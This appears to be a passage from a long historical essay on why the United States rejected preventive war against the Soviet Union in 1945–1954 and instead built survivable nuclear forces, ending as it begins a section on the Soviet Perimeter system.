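Gentile (2000) argues in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States soon after Hiroshima. Airmen believed that no defence could stop every bomber, so the best protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. General Orvil Anderson went furthest, writing in a report on the bombing of Japan that an enemy commits an act of war as soon as it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, attacking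 the force first would be self-defence.

The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reached a similar view in December 1947. It wanted the country to redefine aggression so that the armed forces could act before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed those paragraphs and sent them to President Truman, saying that such a change was a political decision for him. They did not argue against it. Defense Secretary James Forrestal's covering letter discussed a law under which the president would order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack, although retaliation normally means responding to one.

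Gentile uses "preventive war" for both the Bikini board's position and Anderson's. But the board was mostly worried about an enemy about to attack, and striking such an enemy would be pre-emption. Anderson's argument was preventive because he thought an enemy building the force was reason enough to strike. Separating the two ideas leaves fewer officers who supported preventive war than Gentile's account suggests.

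In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon gave the Joint Chiefs its estimate of what an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would achieve. According to Gentile's summary of the report, the bombing would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but it would not break the population's will and might unite people behind their government. The committee still thought the bomb valuable, because nothing else could do serious damage to Soviet war production so quickly. But planners assumed in their next emergency war plan that bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union.

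Three months later, on 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Harmon committee had considered an enemy that could not retaliate with atomic weapons. American planners now also had to work out how to destroy Soviet atomic forces before they could reach the United States.

### NSC 68 and the case for war

In early 1950 Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that wrote *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy. It compared four options: continuing existing programmes, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies.

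The drafters were most worried about 1954. They forecast that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Nitze’s “Bludgeon”* (2004) reprints the planners' guess that 40 to 60 per cent of the Soviet bombs sent would reach their targets. At that rate, an arsenal of 200 could put about 100 bombs on targets in the United States, enough to damage the country seriously.

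Supporters of preventive war argued that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and avoided open fighting only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would probably never mobilise enough strength without the crisis of a war. Nitze's team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but explained why they rejected it.

Their first objection was military. At the time, the United States could launch only an atomic offensive, and they did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender. The Soviet army could still take most or all of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, in which Western Europe might lose its free institutions and much of its ability to recover.

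NSC 68 also objected that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just. Such doubts would be greater still in Western Europe, especially after a Soviet occupation in which the occupiers had killed their most articulate opponents. This would make it harder to build a peaceful order after a victory. NSC 68 acknowledged that these considerations could not be measured, but gave them as much weight as the military ones.

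The United States ruled out preventive war but not pre-emption, which meant striking first if a Soviet attack was already under way or about to begin. This distinction shaped later American war plans.

A less familiar passage considers a surprise attack that the United States might launch in desperation, after years of isolation in which the Soviet Union had taken over Eurasia. Even if the attack succeeded, the drafters wrote, the United States would face "appalling tasks" in restoring order. They thought success so unlikely that the only rational choice was a different approach.

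NSC 68 recommended a military build-up in the hope of delaying the year of danger beyond 1954. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the government adopted the paper, and military spending rose from 6.9 per cent of national output in the 1951 budget year to 13.8 per cent in 1953, according to *NSC 68 and the Soviet threat* (1991).

### Two officials say it in public

In August 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should declare its willingness to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace" (as quoted in Gentile). TIME's *Background For War*, also from 1950, reports that he proposed "a war of aggression for peace". Matthews also spoke of Americans becoming aggressors for peace, so the magazine seems to have combined two parts of the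 speech.

The State Department announced that it had not cleared the speech and that the United States did not favour starting a war of any kind. On 1 September Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and had no place in the policy of a democracy. Matthews kept his post until the following year.

Anderson was less fortunate. He was by then commandant of the Air War College, where he lectured on the need to hit Soviet air power first. Soon after Matthews's speech, he told a newspaper that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from the college. Gentile attributes the removal to Anderson's having publicly challenged the official policy of containing the Soviet Union and frightened Americans. His superiors had tolerated similar arguments in the classroom for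 three years.

The two cases show that the government wanted public talk of preventive war to stop. They are weaker evidence of what it thought in private, because a government secretly considering a surprise attack would also have silenced anyone who discussed it publicly.

### Eisenhower and the decision of 1954

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953. In August the Soviet Union tested a bomb with thermonuclear fuel, while the National Security Council was reviewing all of American strategy. The State Department's *United States National Security Policy*, a collection of official documents, lists a memorandum from the president to the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, soon after the council's meeting of 27 August.

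In that memorandum, written in September 1953, Eisenhower considered what would happen if the United States had to stay ready indefinitely to do the Soviet Union more harm than the Soviets could do in return. This readiness might deter an attack, but he feared that its cost would eventually drive the country into war or some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, American leaders would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose.

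Eisenhower raised this as a question and did not recommend war, but he was privately considering preventive war when the United States had about ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Unlike most advocates, who feared that the Soviet Union would overtake American defences, he feared that the defences would work but ruin the country paying for them. In the earlier sum, his worry is about h, the cost of the hedge, which has to be paid every year.

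In 1954 the Advance Study Group, a planning body that worked for the Joint Chiefs, went further and suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen weapons became a serious threat to American territory. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. That August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. Given what he had written to Dulles eleven months earlier, he had either changed his mind or chosen not to share his doubts with the press.

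The formal rejection came at the end of the year in NSC 5440, a draft of basic security policy. In it, the planning staff of the National Security Council (1954) ruled out "the concept of preventive war" for the United States and its allies, along with any act intended to provoke war. The planners acknowledged that only agreements with Moscow or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, but judged that starting such action was unacceptable to both the United States and its major allies.

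A bracketed passage in the draft also contained a strategic argument that if Soviet leaders concluded the United States was bent on aggressive war, they might feel they had no choice but to start one at a time that suited them. The planners therefore wanted the United States to make clear, in its words and conduct, that it did not intend to provoke a war.

When the National Security Council (1954) discussed the draft on 21 December, Dulles remarked that "of course we have ruled out preventive war", and Treasury Secretary George Humphrey said it was obviously out. Most of the discussion was about milder proposals. The Joint Chiefs wanted a more dynamic policy towards the Communist powers, and Dulles thought some people were proposing that the United States use its atomic superiority, while it lasted, to force a change in the Soviet system. He assumed this would mean overthrowing the governments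 of China and Eastern Europe.

Dulles had some sympathy for this policy, having campaigned for a more dynamic one in 1952. But he expected it to lead to general war. Even if it did not, the Soviet Union would still have its nuclear weapons, which he regarded as the main problem. The policy might break up the Soviet bloc, but it would almost certainly break up the Western alliance too, because the allies would never go along with it. An ultimatum forbidding any further Soviet expansion had the same weaknesses.

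Eisenhower brought up preventive war once in the recorded discussion, to object to Humphrey's suggestion of defending only a few key areas and letting India go. He replied that if India were lost, the West would lose the Middle East too, and that Humphrey was in effect calling for a situation that would make preventive war necessary. By this time he used the idea mainly to warn where a bad policy would lead. In January 1955 the council adopted a revised version of the policy, NSC 5501, which still rejected preventive war.

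### Whether a disarming strike was available

The table compares the two arsenals with what Nitze's team had expected. The American figures come from declassified government records, and the Soviet figures are later estimates by outside researchers.

| | American warheads, end of year | Soviet warheads, end of year | Soviet bombs forecast in 1950, middle of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | – |
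| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 200 |

*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) gives a somewhat higher American total of over 1,000 for the end of 1952. On either count, the United States was far ahead throughout. The forecast was fairly good, although it overestimated Soviet progress at the beginning and end of the period. American leaders therefore had a reasonable idea of how quickly their advantage would shrink.

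On the numbers alone, the best time for the United States to strike was at the start of this period. If an attack had destroyed 90 per cent of the Soviet bombs in 1950, there would have been a roughly even chance that one survived. An equally effective attack in 1954 would have left about 15, and if half of those had got through, the United States and its allies would have lost seven or eight targets.

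But the attackers had to find the bombs first. In 1950 TIME guessed that the Soviet stockpile was larger than 10 and smaller than 60, and said that Anderson's five "nests" must be factories. Bombing them would stop production but leave the finished bombs wherever the Soviet government had hidden them. The United States did not regularly photograph the Soviet interior until its U-2 spy planes began flying there in 1956. Even if the Soviet Union had only five bombs, missing one would have left it with a fifth of its arsenal.

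American forces were also poorly prepared to use the bombs they had. Every bomb in the 1948 stockpile was of a single type, which Njolstad describes as a clumsy weapon that took 39 people more than two days to assemble. Until the Korean War, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept all the weapons and would release them only on the president's order. Crews would then have had to fly the parts to forward bases and assemble them there. Truman did not tell his military planners exactly how many bombs existed, so some of their plans called for more than the country had. Given these conditions, Anderson's promise of results within a week was optimistic.

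By the end of 1952 the force was much better. It had bombs of about 200 kilotons, more than ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and a weapon for attacking hardened targets. War plans now put the destruction of Soviet nuclear forces first. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, later claimed that at one time in the 1950s the United States could have defeated the Soviet Union and lost few aircraft, because Soviet air defences were so weak. He may have been right about the defences, but locating a target is harder than reaching it, and his claim leaves out bombs hidden away from known airfields.

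Soviet forces had improved too. In December 1954, National Security Council planners believed the Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States and devastate major allies, and they expected it would be able to cripple the United States within about five years.

Western Europe was vulnerable to Soviet invasion throughout these years. In the passage that the Air & Space Forces Association reprints, the Joint Chiefs estimated that in 1950 the Soviet Union could overrun all of Western Europe except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. Destroying Soviet atomic bombs would not have prevented this. In the earlier sum, the loss of Western Europe belongs in C, the harm that follows even from a successful strike. If it raised C from 5 to 65, a strike that was certain to disarm the Soviet Union would still have an expected loss of 65, compared with 22 for a poor hedge.

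The United States may have been able to destroy the Soviet nuclear arsenal in a first strike for part of this period, most plausibly from about 1952, when it had a capable bomber force, until the Soviet arsenal grew over the next two years. No planner could have promised that such a strike would succeed, and even if it had, the United States would still have had to fight the Soviet army.

### Weighing the reasons

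Policy papers tend to list every argument for their conclusion and rarely indicate which one mattered most. Comparing 1950 with 1954 helps identify it, because the United States rejected preventive war in both years even though some of the circumstances had changed.

In 1950, the main military objection to preventive war was doubt that bombing would end the war, and the Harmon report gave that doubt solid support. The doubt had weakened by 1954, when the American stockpile was more than five times as large as in 1950 and hydrogen bombs were entering it. The National Security Council still confirmed its rejection of preventive war that year, and the officials who spoke did not base their case on the weakness of American bombing. Doubt about bombing may have been enough to prevent a war in 1950, but it cannot by itself explain the restraint of 1954.

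The Soviet army remained a threat, though the United States was acquiring smaller atomic weapons to use against it. According to Njolstad, the war plans from 1949 also included bombing large ground forces as they moved towards Western Europe. This might have slowed an invasion, but it meant fighting a nuclear war on or near the territory of the allies the United States was trying to save.

Those allies' objections were prominent in 1954, when Dulles and Humphrey both opposed actions far short of preventive war, partly because the United States could lose the alliance. The United States also had a military reason to heed its allies. The early war plans described in Gentile had American bombers flying from Britain, Egypt and India, and the 1954 draft still counted on allied bases. A British government that expected Soviet bombs in return could have refused to let the bombers take off. The United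 States could have struck without asking, but it would then have needed the same governments' help in the war that followed.

The burden of occupation troubled Eisenhower in particular. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what the United States would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined and without a government. The objection is hard to answer because the Soviet Union could rebuild its weapons unless the war destroyed the Soviet state, and then someone else would have to govern the survivors.

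RAND judged moral revulsion to be a leading factor for both presidents. The documents support this, with two complications. NSC 68 ties the moral objection to political worries about how a surprise attack would affect public support and the peace settlement. And in Eisenhower's memorandum, duty to future generations is a reason to consider starting a war. Moral feeling also made it difficult to advocate preventive war openly. Gentile notes that the ideal of never striking the first blow led officers to speak cryptically. That ideal may also explain why Anderson and Forrestal worked so hard to describe attack as defence or retaliation.

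Leaders had also become more confident that they could live with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. In 1950 Nitze's team had called the build-up costly and dangerous, and promised only that half-measures would be worse. At the National Security Council meeting in December 1954, Dulles expected the Soviet bloc to loosen over time as China and the Eastern European states became more independent. Humphrey was not at all afraid of coexistence, and Defense Secretary Charles Wilson thought communism would ultimately destroy itself. The planners had a military reason for optimism. In their draft, they saw little reason to expect a Soviet attack as long as Moscow doubted that it could knock out America's retaliatory forces, even by surprise.

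The United States rejected preventive war in 1954 probably mainly because its leaders no longer treated the growth of a large Soviet nuclear arsenal as a deadline for action. The other objections, which concerned the alliance, the Soviet army and morality, had already existed in 1950.

### How seriously Washington took the idea

The historian Marc Trachtenberg gave the fullest argument that preventive thinking was serious and widespread, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89). The title refers to American nuclear superiority, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew, even if the United States kept building more weapons. TIME had made the same point in August 1945, when it wrote that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. Trachtenberg argues that this worried officials across the government and affected how much risk they would take at different times. They were cautious in 1950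 and 1951 partly because their forces were weak, and they expected to be able to act more boldly after rearmament.

NSC 68 offers some support for this. It complained that the United States had to either accept local Soviet advances or treat them as grounds for a general war it was not prepared to fight. A government that avoids war because it is unprepared may reconsider once it is prepared. Eisenhower's memorandum and the Advance Study Group's proposal both date from 1953–54, when American forces were far stronger.

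Other accounts give preventive war a much smaller role. Truman wrote in his memoirs that many in the military had advocated it, but he called it foolish to think that war could stop war. The military historian Russell Weigley held that the United States adopted deterrence after August 1945. Gentile counters that planners in those years still aimed to win a war by destroying the Soviet capacity to fight, and that Truman was projecting the later idea of deterrence onto an earlier time.

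Gentile is persuasive about the war plans, but planning to win a war with atomic bombs is different from planning to start one. The studies he describes predicted that war would come from a Soviet miscalculation. No president is known to have ordered preparations for a preventive war, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations both rejected the idea in their main statements of strategy.

Trachtenberg's reading better fits what officials discussed. Preventive war had more than fringe support, with advocates in the armed forces and one among the Pentagon's civilian leaders, and Eisenhower considered it himself. But the sceptical reading better fits what the government decided, since nobody has shown that it came close to acting on the idea, even in 1953–54, when the fear of losing the American nuclear advantage should have been greatest and American forces were at last ready.

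### What a clean strike would have changed

If American bombers had been certain to destroy every Soviet nuclear weapon in 1953, the United States would no longer have feared retaliation against its cities. Allied governments would also have had less to fear, since Nitze's team had warned that a large Soviet arsenal could devastate Britain. Doubt that bombing could force the Soviet Union to surrender would have mattered less, because the United States could have achieved its immediate aim without a surrender.

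A strike that destroyed the Soviet Union's atomic bombs would still have left its army within reach of Western Europe. Even if smaller atomic weapons could have stopped that army, the Soviet state would have remained, with the scientists and the reasons to build another bomb. The United States would have had to occupy the country or be ready to attack again. The moral objection to striking first would also have remained, although it might have been weaker if the targets had been airfields and bomb stores instead of seventy cities.

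The lack of a reliable disarming strike explains only part of American restraint, but the other reasons may not have been enough on their own. Leaders never had to choose between their principles and a strike they knew would work, and it is easier to reject a strike on moral grounds when it is also unlikely to succeed. Some later targets also lacked the Soviet Union's protections. When American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963–64, China had no army positioned to overrun Western Europe, and it did not test its first bomb until October 1964.

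## What the United States did instead: rearmament, plans to strike on warning, and protected forces

After rejecting preventive war, the United States first bought more offensive power. For most of the 1950s its bombers stood in the open on a few dozen airfields, where a small number of Soviet bombs could have destroyed them. Forces that could survive an attack came into service mainly between 1957 and 1962, eight to thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test.

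### The build-up

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000), Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington was already arguing in late 1949 that the country needed a retaliatory force that was always ready and could survive an initial atomic attack. But his main request was for a bigger air force, with 70 combat groups instead of the planned 48. He did not get it, and he left his post in April 1950.

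The Korean War began two months later and led Congress to provide the money. Defence appropriations rose from $14.2 billion in the 1950 budget year to $47.3 billion in 1951 and $59.9 billion in 1952, more than four times the 1950 figure. By mid-1952 the government had adopted a plan for 95 air wings, each roughly equivalent to one of the old groups.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers, grew especially fast. According to Ojserkis's London doctoral thesis, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, SAC had 16 permanent bases at the end of 1950, all in the United States, and two years later it was using 30 there and 11 abroad. Its staff doubled to about 171,000 by the end of 1953. Ojserkis also counts 668 SAC bombers at the end of 1951 and more than 3,000 by 1959, but the later figure probably includes tankers, since SAC's own records for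 1959 show about 1,850 bombers and a little over 1,000 tankers.

The stockpile grew faster still, to more than 18,000 warheads at the end of 1960, about sixty times as many as ten years earlier. One reason was the number of targets. Ojserkis reports that by 1952 the Air Force had plans to attack 5,000 to 6,000 sites in the Soviet Union, several times more than the United States had warheads. Eisenhower then relied even more on nuclear weapons because they were cheaper than large armies, although he left most of the American troops in Europe in place.

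Ojserkis argues that the main cause of this spending was fear of the Soviet army in Europe, which the attack on South Korea made more urgent. Much of the spending had little to do with the threat of a Soviet strike on American bombers. The timing supports Ojserkis. In May 1950, nine months after the Soviet test, Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget request of the post-war years and was looking for further cuts. But the Soviet test had prompted him to order work on the hydrogen bomb that January, before the Korean War. The loss of the atomic monopoly therefore explains the new weapons better than it explains the new divisions in Germany.

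### Striking on warning

A larger bomber force offered protection without concrete shelters or radar, because it could destroy Soviet bombers before they took off. From 1950, American war plans divided targets into three groups: Soviet industry (Delta), Soviet armies advancing on Western Europe (Romeo), and the Soviet ability to deliver atomic weapons (Bravo). NSC 68 had justified attacking the Bravo targets early, saying that the United States should be ready to strike with its full weight once attacked and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

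The historian David Rosenberg later published a Navy captain's notes from a SAC briefing in March 1954. SAC officers described an attack by 735 bombers that would cross the Soviet radar screen from many directions at about the same time. General LeMay said he was not advocating preventive war, but he thought the United States would strike first if pushed far enough into a corner.

These were plans for pre-emption because they depended on a sign that the Soviet Union was about to attack. Without that sign, the United States would not send its bombers, however large the Soviet arsenal became. A preventive war could have used the same bombers against the same airfields, but a president could have ordered it without evidence of an imminent attack.

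LeMay's "corner" was a loose standard of evidence for attacking. In 1957 he reportedly told Robert Sprague, an industrialist advising the government, that he would attack if he saw Soviet bombers massing, and that this was his own policy, not the nation's. A commander who followed that policy might have attacked in response to a Soviet exercise and called it pre-emption.

Analysts at RAND, which advised the Air Force, doubted that pre-emption could protect the country. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) argued that an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide to strike first, and might lose surprise through a leak. The evidence of a coming attack would also be ambiguous, because Soviet preparations to attack might look much like preparations to withstand one. One intelligence estimate held that the Soviet Union could have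 sent 250 aircraft in 1955 without giving any sign beforehand.

SAC would also have had trouble finding the Soviet bombers. RAND's earlier study of bomber bases warned that the bombers might be deep inside the Soviet radar network, which would give them time to escape, and that American knowledge of Soviet airfields was getting worse. SAC would have destroyed the main industrial targets, which were easier to hit, before it destroyed much of the Soviet bomber force.

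American bombers were also slow to get ready. Under the plan at the time, most would have flown overseas after war began and spent several days at foreign bases before their first strike. They could hardly have struck before a Soviet attack that was hours away. And if they stayed unprotected while they prepared, they gave Soviet leaders a reason to attack sooner. RAND wrote that if SAC were large but exposed, the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first".

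### The bomber-basing study

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND for advice on where to put its bombers. The mathematician Albert Wohlstetter led the work and finished the main analysis in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), began with four distances: from a base to its targets, to good entry points through Soviet defences, to its supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. A base close to the Soviet Union was nearer both its targets and the places an attack could come from.

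The main American bomber, the B-47, could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Its targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the United States. Wohlstetter's team compared four ways of covering that distance in the years 1956–61, using the same bombers and home bases for each. They calculated how much it would cost to destroy Soviet industrial targets with each system while Soviet bombers were attacking that system. They also allowed both sides to adapt. For instance, the Soviet defenders could move their fighters if the Americans always came from the north.

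| Wartime system | Result |
|---|---|
| Bombers operate from bases near the Soviet Union | Moderate cost if the Soviet Union uses 30 bombs against the force, but very high if it uses 120 |
| Bombers operate from overseas bases farther back | Worst overall, with long flights and almost as much danger on the ground |
| Bombers fly from the United States and refuel only in the air | Safer on the ground, but very expensive |
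| Bombers fly from the United States and land briefly overseas to refuel | Cheapest, and least affected by the number of Soviet bombs |

Refuelling in the air was expensive because the tankers burned fuel to reach the bombers. Extending the B-47's reach to 3,600 miles tripled the system's cost, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. A summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of the industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with refuelling in the air as on the ground. A ground refuelling base added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing.

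With the defences planned for 1956, a mass Soviet raid using 120 bombs against SAC's home bases could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If the crews had enough warning to fly away, losses would be under 20 per cent. If those rates applied to the whole planned force of about 1,600 B-47s, 240 to 400 aircraft would survive without enough warning and at least 1,280 with it.

Extra defences at overseas bases would also have helped. They would have raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost of each surviving bomber by 35 per cent, which implies that the proportion surviving would have doubled (1.30 divided by 0.65 is 2). The team still advised against relying on them, because the Soviet Union could answer more bases with more bombs, and stronger shelters with bigger ones. Neither response would destroy bombers that were not at the bases.

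The recommended system therefore kept bombers in the United States and had them land overseas at irregular times, staying two or three hours at the bases nearest the enemy. Closing those bases would be hard too. To be 80 per cent sure of closing 35 of the 60 by cratering their runways, the Soviet Union would need about 300 large bombs, twice as many as it had at the end of 1954 according to later estimates. It would then have none left to attack the bombers in the United States.

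Wohlstetter and colleagues also wanted SAC to separate the decision to fly its bombers to safety from the decision to go to war. Radar operators would count unidentified aircraft, and if the number passed a set level, the bombers would take off automatically. The level could be low enough to cause two or three false alarms a year, which would serve as practice. False alarms would be tolerable because bombers, unlike missiles fired on warning, can turn back.

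The Air Force began to change its plans before the full report appeared. By early 1954 it intended to keep some B-47 wings in the United States and send them through overseas bases only to refuel.

### The Killian panel and the missile threat

In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a wider review of surprise attack. In its February 1955 report, the panel urged him to speed up work on long-range missiles, improve early warning, make SAC less vulnerable on the ground, and develop a medium-range missile that ships could carry.

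The panel also expected American superiority to peak within a few years, when the United States could deliver a decisive attack and the Soviet Union could not. Later, perhaps within a decade, it expected either country to be able to destroy the other. Supporters of preventive war had used a very similar forecast to argue for an early attack, but the panel argued for better warning and protection, along with diplomacy that used the advantage while it lasted.

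Missiles would make it much harder for bombers to fly to safety. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with almost no warning.

By 1956 RAND had a fuller programme of about fifty measures, including more radar to the south, spare airfields for bombers to use after an attack, and shelters for aircraft and crews. In one test, a hypothetical force of 500 Soviet heavy bombers crossed the Arctic radar line, giving more than four hours' warning on average. About 120 still reached SAC's bases, and only 12 per cent of SAC's aircraft got away ready to fight. Keeping a third of the force on constant alert raised that share to slightly more than a third.

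The programme would have cost about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. RAND took no position on how many bombers the country should have, but it recommended spending that share on protection whatever the number. The threat American planners were buying protection against turned out to be smaller than the one in the test. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1961.

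### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 convinced many Americans that they had fallen behind in missiles. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" a year later, Wohlstetter complained that the government had responded by ordering more missiles and bombers, as if deterrence meant matching the enemy's numbers. He wanted the government to ask how many of its weapons would still work after a Soviet attack.

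Wohlstetter was especially critical of people who assumed the Soviet Union would attack in a convenient way, over the Arctic and straight through the American radar. He called these assumptions "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies". The columnist Joseph Alsop had taken comfort in the belief that an attacker would have to hit 400 SAC bases in NATO countries alone. Wohlstetter replied that the real number was less than a tenth of that.

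He also did not think any single remedy would work. Dispersal helped, but a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years and would still be a single target. An additional base cost far more than the extra weapon the Soviet Union would need to destroy it, so the attacker had the cost advantage, as it usually does against missile defences.

Wohlstetter also corrected a popular belief that a third of SAC's bombers were always in the air. In 1956 they averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4 per cent of the time, including flights with no bombs aboard. Ojserkis describes SAC as trying to keep bombers in the air at all times from the Korean War onwards, but if it was, it had made little progress by 1956.

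### From proposal to service

The table lists early official or RAND proposals for each measure and the dates when the forces began operating. Some of the ideas are older than these proposals.

| Hedge | Proposal or plan | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic early-warning radar | 1952 | 1957 |
| Bombers spread over more American bases | By 1956, a plan to go from 29 to 55 | Late 1950s and early 1960s |
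| Ground alert, with armed bombers and crews ready to leave within about 15 minutes | By 1956, a plan for a third of the force | October 1957, reaching a third in May 1960 |
| Airborne alert, with armed bombers always in flight | Trials from 1958 | Regular flights by 1961, ended in January 1968 |
| Hardened missiles | Protection against missile attack studied from 1954 | First missiles in underground silos in 1962 |
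| Missile submarines | Killian panel, 1955 | First patrol in November 1960 |

The quickest measures changed how crews used existing aircraft. Silos and submarines took longer because engineers had to design new missiles for them. The first American intercontinental missiles, which went on alert in 1959, stood above ground and would have been easy to destroy. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled missile that crews could fire from its silo within minutes, followed in October 1962.

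The airborne alert was partly a stopgap. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen recommended it as an emergency measure while the country built more hardened missiles. They also wanted SAC to spread its B-47s over more airfields in an emergency, and to replace exposed command posts and telephone lines with a mix of deeply buried and mobile ones.

### Palomares and Thule

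Keeping armed bombers in the air protected them from a surprise attack but put people on the ground at risk of an accident. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that a larger airborne alert would increase this risk and worry American allies, whose territory lay under many of the routes.

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its tanker above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on hitting the ground and scattered plutonium over the area, but there was no nuclear explosion. A third bomb landed almost intact, and the fourth fell into the sea, where the US Navy took nearly three months to recover it. American crews removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants.

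SAC reduced the flights but did not stop them. Two years later, on 21 January 1968, fire broke out in a B-52 near Thule, an American base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew escaped before the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs detonated and spread plutonium across the ice. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially allowed no nuclear weapons on its territory. SAC ended the armed flights almost immediately.

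The bomber flying near Thule also monitored the base's missile-warning radar. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it, which was meant to keep commanders from mistaking some other failure for an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the radar, commanders in the United States could have lost both sources of information at once and might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

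By 1968 the United States had about a thousand Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines, so it could end the airborne alert without weakening its deterrent much. Ending it in 1961 would have been a harder choice. Some other risks had technical remedies. Wohlstetter and Rowen had suggested locks that would keep a weapon from working until a responsible command sent a code, and the United States began fitting them to nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. These locks help prevent unauthorised use, but they don't protect people on the ground when a bomber crashes.

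### How much was service rivalry?

A sceptic could explain many of these purchases by rivalry between the services rather than fear of a Soviet first strike. The Air Force wanted bombers, and the Navy and Army wanted a share of the nuclear mission. According to Ojserkis, the other services complained that the Air Force favoured strategic bombing because it gave the Air Force the leading role. The Navy developed an atomic bomb small enough for a light attack jet, and the Army built an atomic cannon so unwieldy that it sometimes tipped over. Neither weapon did much to protect the country's retaliatory force.

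Rivalry between the services also affected the debate over submarines. Supporters of "minimum deterrence", a theory popular in the Navy and the Army, argued that a small force able to kill perhaps ten million Russians would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, particularly if the force kept moving. The theory suited the Navy, which was building the submarines, and threatened the Air Force's budget. Wohlstetter and Rowen replied that the Soviet Union had lost more than twice that many people in the Second World War and recovered. They concluded that strategic forces needed more money and that the Air Force should keep the main role.

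Wohlstetter and Rowen worked for an organisation the Air Force paid, so their conclusion deserves some suspicion. But they criticised their sponsor's side too. Some opponents of minimum deterrence claimed that a Soviet surprise attack could not disarm the United States, yet that American bombers could blunt the Soviet force after such an attack. Wohlstetter and Rowen pointed out that blunting the Soviet force after being attacked was much harder than disarming the United States by surprise.

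The basing study is stronger evidence that fear of a counterforce strike mattered. It recommended that the Air Force abandon its planned overseas operating bases, and the Air Force began to do so even though no other service would lose anything as a result. Ground alert tired SAC's crews, added maintenance and left fewer hours for training. An organisation concerned only with its own size would have preferred extra aircraft.

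SAC was much less willing to pay for hardened shelters. It never built the ones RAND recommended for its bombers, and it kept adding bombers while many of its bases lacked adequate warning. Rivalry and the habit of measuring strength by numbers probably explain much of the American arsenal's size, and why the country built silos and submarines at the same time. They are much weaker explanations for why SAC kept its crews beside the runway, or why it moved its bombers back to the United States from bases much closer to their targets.

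## Whether Perimeter was an answer to Pershing II

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had too many missiles for an enemy to be confident of destroying them all, but it was still vulnerable to decapitation, an attack that killed its leaders or cut their communications. Soviet engineers therefore built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders after such an attack. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

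Soviet engineers had been working on Perimeter for nine years when the first Pershing II became operational. These dates do not fit the popular account that Moscow built Perimeter because of Pershing II, an accurate American missile in West Germany that could have killed Soviet leaders within minutes.

### How Perimeter worked

The arms control researcher Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes Perimeter as one channel in a larger command system. When Soviet radars or satellites detected an attack, the leaders could issue a preliminary command, which allowed command posts to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything itself. The command posts would normally wait for the leaders to give that order. If they lost contact with the leaders and had firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue it themselves.

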